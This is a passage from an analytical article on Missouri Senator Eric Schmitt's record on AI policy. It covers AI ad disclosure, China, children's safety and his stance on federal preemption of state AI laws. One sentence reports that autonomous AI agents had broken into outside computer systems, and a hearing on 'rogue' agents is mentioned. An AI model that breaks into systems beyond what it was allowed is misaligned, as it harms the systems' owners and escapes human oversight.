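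His third fight came at the July committee session that approved the institute bill. FCC chairwoman Jessica Rosenworcel wanted political advertisements on radio and television to disclose their use of AI. Schmitt offered an amendment to block the plan, saying the FCC had "no legal authority at all to impose controls on political speech". The Democratic-controlled committee rejected it 14–12, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rosenworcel's AI Ad Disclosure Plan Survives Senate Test* (2024).

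Schmitt said the Federal Election Commission had "come out and said" that the FCC lacked authority, citing a letter from the election commission's chairman, Sean Cooksey. He also called the FCC's plan censorship. Rosenworcel denied this on the grounds that a campaign could still say what it liked as long as it disclosed the AI. Forcing a speaker to add a label does raise First Amendment questions, but a year later Schmitt asked Kratsios whether the government favored "disclosure requirements" for chatbots, apparently without the same alarm.

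### China, chips and defense

At the May 2025 hearing, Schmitt began by asking Altman what had gone wrong with regulation in Europe. Altman said OpenAI often released new products later there because of a long approval process. Schmitt then estimated that China was two to six months behind the United States in large language models and perhaps a couple of years behind in chips, and asked whether it would catch up faster as companies designed chips, models and products together. Altman thought American companies could stay ahead by having the most popular products, because they learn from their users.

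If Schmitt's estimates were right, America's larger advantage was in chips, and export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips to China, might matter more than light regulation. He appears to have said very little about these controls. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) named five cosponsors from both parties for a 2026 bill on advanced chip exports by Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Schmitt was not among them. He did cosponsor a 2025 bill called the Dismantling Ideological Policies for Semiconductors and Science Act, according to LegiPlex's *Eric Schmitt Authored & Sponsored Legislation*.

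He has been more active on Chinese equipment and information. On the day he lost the vote on political advertisements, the committee passed his amendment to fund the removal of Chinese equipment from American telecom networks. In his office's *Senator Schmitt Amendment Aimed to Protect Americans from Chinese Telecom Network Equipment* (2024), he called for separating critical networks from China "as quickly as possible". He also got a provision into that year's defense bill requiring defense contractors that do business in China to give their American arms the same information that their Chinese arms report to the Communist Party.

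Schmitt was hostile to the Chinese government before he took an interest in AI. In March 2025, after China declined to appear in his COVID-19 suit, a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion, though the money may be hard to collect.

### Children and rogue agents

Schmitt is more willing to regulate technology when children use it. At a Commerce Committee hearing on January 15, 2026, he asked why YouTube shows young children so many ads, and whether YouTube and TikTok knowingly design features to be addictive to children. The psychologist Jean Twenge said they do, and that the companies' own research shows the harm. Another witness, the pediatrician Jenny Radesky, described YouTubers teaching one another to make AI-generated nursery rhymes to earn advertising money.

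Schmitt told the witnesses that it was "much harder to deal with adults" because of First Amendment issues, companies' terms of service and what algorithms do. "But with kids, we have the ability to do something about that", he said, without specifying what (Senator Schmitt's office, *Senator Schmitt Questions Witnesses About the Dangers Posed by Excessive Screentime*, 2026). In April, the Judiciary Committee, on which he sits, unanimously approved a bill to ban AI companions for minors (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

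The debate in Congress widened that autumn. AI agents, which act on their own, had broken into outside computer systems, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risks. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes new bipartisan cooperation on regulation, while Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. At a hearing on September 30, Missouri's other Republican senator, Josh Hawley, argued that companies should be liable for agents they build recklessly. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that two Republican colleagues, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China.

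Schmitt appears to have said nothing publicly in 2026 about catastrophic risk or rogue agents. He isn't on the committee that held Hawley's hearing, so he had no occasion to speak there. His older arguments have limited application here. Testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network doesn't restrict anybody's opinions, and if Congress required the tests, nobody could say that an agency had invented the power. Schmitt could still object to the cost for small developers, although a threshold like Biden's would exempt most of them. He could also object that tests take time, and by his own estimate the American lead in language models was only two to six months.

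## Does Schmitt support overriding state AI laws?

Schmitt apparently supports overriding state AI laws, though he seems to have addressed the question directly only once, at a roundtable with Kansas City technology leaders on October 14, 2025. "It's probably important for the federal government to come in and preempt this," he told them, as Wilmore (2025) reported in *Missouri’s weapon in the AI race with China*. He asked them to imagine Kansas with one set of AI rules and Missouri with another, and said, "That's not going to work."

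Kara Lowe, who runs the KC Tech Council, which hosted the event, complained that differing state rules burden small and mid-sized companies more than those with "large compliance teams". Schmitt agreed. He wanted to make sure that big companies didn't block out "little tech", so his case for preemption is partly his old complaint about monopolies. Kansas City is a good example for his case because its metropolitan area spans Missouri and Kansas, and even a tiny company there may have customers in both states. But businesses there already deal with two states' tax and employment laws, so the example doesn't prove that two sets of AI rules would be unworkable.

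Schmitt said "probably", and he didn't say which state laws Congress should override, for how long, or what should replace them. Wilmore writes that Schmitt thought federal regulation could help, which suggests he had national rules in mind and not just an end to state ones. But that is a reporter's summary, and Schmitt's quoted words don't make this clear.

### Indirect evidence from college sports and car emissions

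Schmitt has supported federal preemption outside AI, in college sports. States have passed conflicting laws on how college athletes can earn money from their names, images and likenesses. In February 2026, his office's *National Blueprint for College Athletics* (2026) proposed replacing this "patchwork" with "one federal standard". He then helped with and cosponsored the Protect College Sports Act, according to KCUR's *Missouri U.S. Sen. Schmitt co-sponsors deal* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *PCSA Fact Sheet* (2026) says the bill would preempt any state law that undermines its main rules.

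That sounds much like what he said about Kansas and Missouri. But the sports bill contains detailed national rules, so a senator could support it and still reject a law that overrode state AI rules without replacing them.

On August 6, 2026, Schmitt introduced a resolution to repeal a 2009 federal waiver that lets California set its own vehicle emissions standards, according to his office's *Schmitt Leads Effort to Repeal California’s Vehicle Emission Standards* (2026). "One state should not have the power to set national policy", he said in a statement in *Lummis, GOP Colleagues Lead Charge Against California Air Resources Board*, from Senator Cynthia Lummis's office. People who want to preempt California's AI laws make much the same argument. But the waiver is an exception to a federal law that generally bars states from setting their own standards for new cars, and AI has no comparable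 national rule.

Schmitt has almost no official record on AI preemption. GovInfo's 2025 index of his Senate activity, *SCHMITT, ERIC (a Senator from Missouri)*, lists no bill to preempt state AI laws and no floor remarks on AI. It does list him as a cosponsor of a bill to stop states from setting emissions standards for existing locomotives.

Schmitt also used his time at the September 2025 hearing, where he read out ChatGPT's answers, to ask about bias rather than preemption. At the same hearing, Cruz asked Kratsios whether the administration supported preempting state AI laws. Kratsios called a patchwork of state rules "anti-innovation" and said it favored big companies with "armies of lawyers", according to Digital Liberty's *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*. Five weeks later, in Kansas City, Schmitt endorsed preemption with an argument similar to Kratsios's.

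### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

By then Schmitt had already voted on the subject, and seemingly on the other side.

In May 2025, a House committee approved a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Cantwell explains in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that the Senate version of June 5 would have required states to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for high-speed internet. A state could in principle keep its AI laws by giving up the money. Republicans later softened the condition so that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

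Shortly before the vote, Cruz made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who feared that the moratorium would undo her state's law against using AI to misuse artists' voices. The deal cut the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on children's online safety and copyright, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate*. But a state law was exempt only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that this condition could still block the laws Blackburn wanted to save.

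Blackburn soon abandoned the deal and offered an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025). Insurance Journal identifies Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, as the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, so Schmitt must have voted to remove it.

His vote is almost no evidence of his view of preemption. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it. The compromise had already collapsed, and Republicans were trying to finish President Trump's tax bill. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes a 27-hour voting session, after which the bill passed 51–50. A Republican who liked preemption had little reason to vote to keep a provision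 that was already lost. Schmitt spoke about the tax bill on the Senate floor the day before, but GovInfo lists those remarks under the budget and Medicaid.

### Trump's order and the White House framework

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republican leaders considered adding it to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, from the Center for American Progress. The leaders dropped the idea even though the White House was pressing Congress for a national framework. Fox News named Blackburn, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Josh Hawley of Missouri among the Senate Republicans who opposed a moratorium. Schmitt sits on the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense bill, but he does not appear to have taken a public position.

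In December, Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law that way, so the order created a task force under the attorney general to challenge "onerous" ones in court. The St. Joseph Post (2026) reported that states with such laws would also lose their remaining "non-deployment" money from BEAD, which is money not needed to build networks. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* notes that the order exempts child safety measures.

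Federal agencies were slow to carry out other parts of the order. By June 2026, the Commerce Department still hadn't published its evaluation of onerous state laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). That held up the FCC, which was supposed to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The FCC's role is awkward for Schmitt because in 2024 he denied that the agency could make political advertisers disclose their use of AI. If the FCC can't require a label on a radio ad, it is hard to see how it could write disclosure rules for AI developers and override state laws. Schmitt could answer that his objection concerned political speech, but he seems to have said nothing about the order. According to the office of Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, Schatz led a group of senators in introducing a bill to repeal the order.

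In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to create a single "minimally burdensome" standard, "not fifty discordant ones", according to the National Law Review. The president could not do this himself. The White House framework also promised to respect federalism. Schmitt could have supported it without contradicting anything he said in Kansas City, but no public endorsement by him has turned up.

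### The bills of 2026

Members of Congress then wrote bills that treated state laws differently. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption provision in another proposal, the Great American AI Act (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that paired preemption with much stronger federal rules. Under that draft, AI companies would owe a legal duty of care and the government could block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

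Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, including a revised bill from Trahan, that would leave stronger state laws in place. Each would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models. None had become law at the time.

These bills would set a floor, a federal standard that every company must meet but that states may go beyond. The White House wants something closer to a ceiling, which states may not exceed. If Schmitt meant what he said about Kansas and Missouri, a floor wouldn't satisfy him, because the two states could still have different rules. He might also object to a federal regulator with the power to block models, since a future administration could appoint its head.

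He has not said publicly which he would choose. His office's *Press Releases* page lists ten announcements between August 6 and September 18, 2026, while the Senate draft was in the news. Their headlines cover topics including college sports, immigration and emergency medical workers, but not AI.

### Missouri's AI liability bill

Trump's December order became an issue in Schmitt's own state in the spring of 2026, when Joe Nicola, a Republican state senator, brought a bill on legal liability for AI to the floor. Two fellow Republicans worried that the bill would violate the order and cost Missouri broadband money. MultiState put the sum at risk at $900 million, more than half of the $1.7 billion that the St. Joseph Post says the state won from the broadband program. Nicola has spoken of almost $90 million, which would still be a serious loss for rural areas that depend on the program.

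Nicola replied that Texas had passed AI laws without losing any money. He also raised the matter with the White House, but officials there opposed the bill as written. The Daily Signal's *White House Strong-Arms 2 More States on AI* reports similar pressure on Republicans in Florida and Utah. The White House told the outlet that its national policy would protect children and "prevent censorship". In Tennessee, a Republican senator who had promoted a bill on advanced AI models and chatbots accepted an amendment removing the part on advanced models, according to MultiState.

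In the Missouri dispute, Schmitt's preference for national rules conflicted with the wishes of a legislator from his own party, and a large federal grant was at stake. Schmitt does not appear to have commented on the dispute.

Hawley's position is much clearer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that he and Blackburn both vowed to strip the 2025 moratorium from the tax bill. Hawley was Missouri's attorney general immediately before Schmitt, so both have experience enforcing state law. Although he objects to stopping the states from regulating AI, Hawley also wants Washington to regulate it. His office's introduction to Hawley (2026), *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*, lists six of his AI bills, on subjects including chatbots, data centers and jobs.

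### One standard or fifty?

Schmitt made the practical argument for preemption in Kansas City. A chatbot is available in every state on the day of its release, and a small company can't easily build fifty versions of it. Preemption could also be temporary. In January 2026, a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), asked Congress to override certain state laws for a limited time while it worked out a lasting national framework.

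But Congress may never produce the framework. It was still far from agreement in September 2026, and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Preempting state laws without a federal replacement would leave many subjects with no AI-specific rules, although general laws on fraud or negligence might still apply. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told a reporter that she too disliked a patchwork and would welcome a strong federal law, but wanted states to keep legislating "until that exists" (WYSU, 2026). Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) instead argues from the experience of earlier technologies that a federal framework has to preempt state laws because a patchwork is costly and self-defeating. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argues that the dispute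 over preemption is holding up the framework.

A second argument for preemption is that it would stop states from dictating what AI models may say. This argument would suit Schmitt better than the one he used. Cruz blamed the moratorium's defeat partly on left-wing groups that wanted "to use blue state regulations to mandate woke AI", Newser reports. Vice President JD Vance has said that preemption would keep "progressive" states from controlling AI's future, according to Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). If California required changes to a model's answers, and the developer sold one model nationwide, Missourians would get the changed answers too. Schmitt made a similar point about cars, but does not appear to have made it about AI.

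Conservatives can also use this argument against preemption. Blackburn said the moratorium could let technology companies go on exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives", since it would stop Republican states from protecting them as well. Schmitt has a further reason for caution, because his best-known lawsuit accused federal officials, not state ones, of controlling what Americans could say. If Congress gives Washington sole authority over AI models, the next administration that wants to influence their answers will face no competing state rules. A federal law could forbid such interference, but Schmitt would then be relying on the federal government, the level of government he trusted least as attorney general.

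### Can a champion of state power support preemption?

Schmitt's 25 suits against the Biden administration conflict less with support for preemption than they seem to. A state can argue that an agency has exceeded its powers, or that officials have violated the First Amendment, and still accept that Congress may regulate trade between states. Cruz, who also calls himself a supporter of states' rights, argued at a conference in Washington that the Constitution's commerce clause exists to prevent conflicting state rules of this sort, MeriTalk reports.

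The clause gives Congress a strong claim to regulate a product sold across the country. It doesn't settle whether Congress should use that power, and some of what states want to regulate is hardly interstate commerce. A resolution in the Kansas Legislature opposes even a temporary suspension of the state's authority over AI, including its use in elections, courts and policing. Schmitt used Kansas to illustrate why separate rules wouldn't work. A law written to fix his problem could set one standard for chatbots sold in both states and still let Kansas decide how its own judges and police use AI.

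His Senate record suggests that he decides case by case whether the states or the federal government should be in charge, as plenty of senators do. In 2025, according to GovInfo, he cosponsored both a bill to let states opt out of some federal education requirements and the bill to stop states from regulating locomotives. He could defend supporting both by saying that schools are local while locomotives, like AI models, cross state lines. His remark about Kansas and Missouri suggests this reasoning, but he does not seem to have spelled out the constitutional argument himself.
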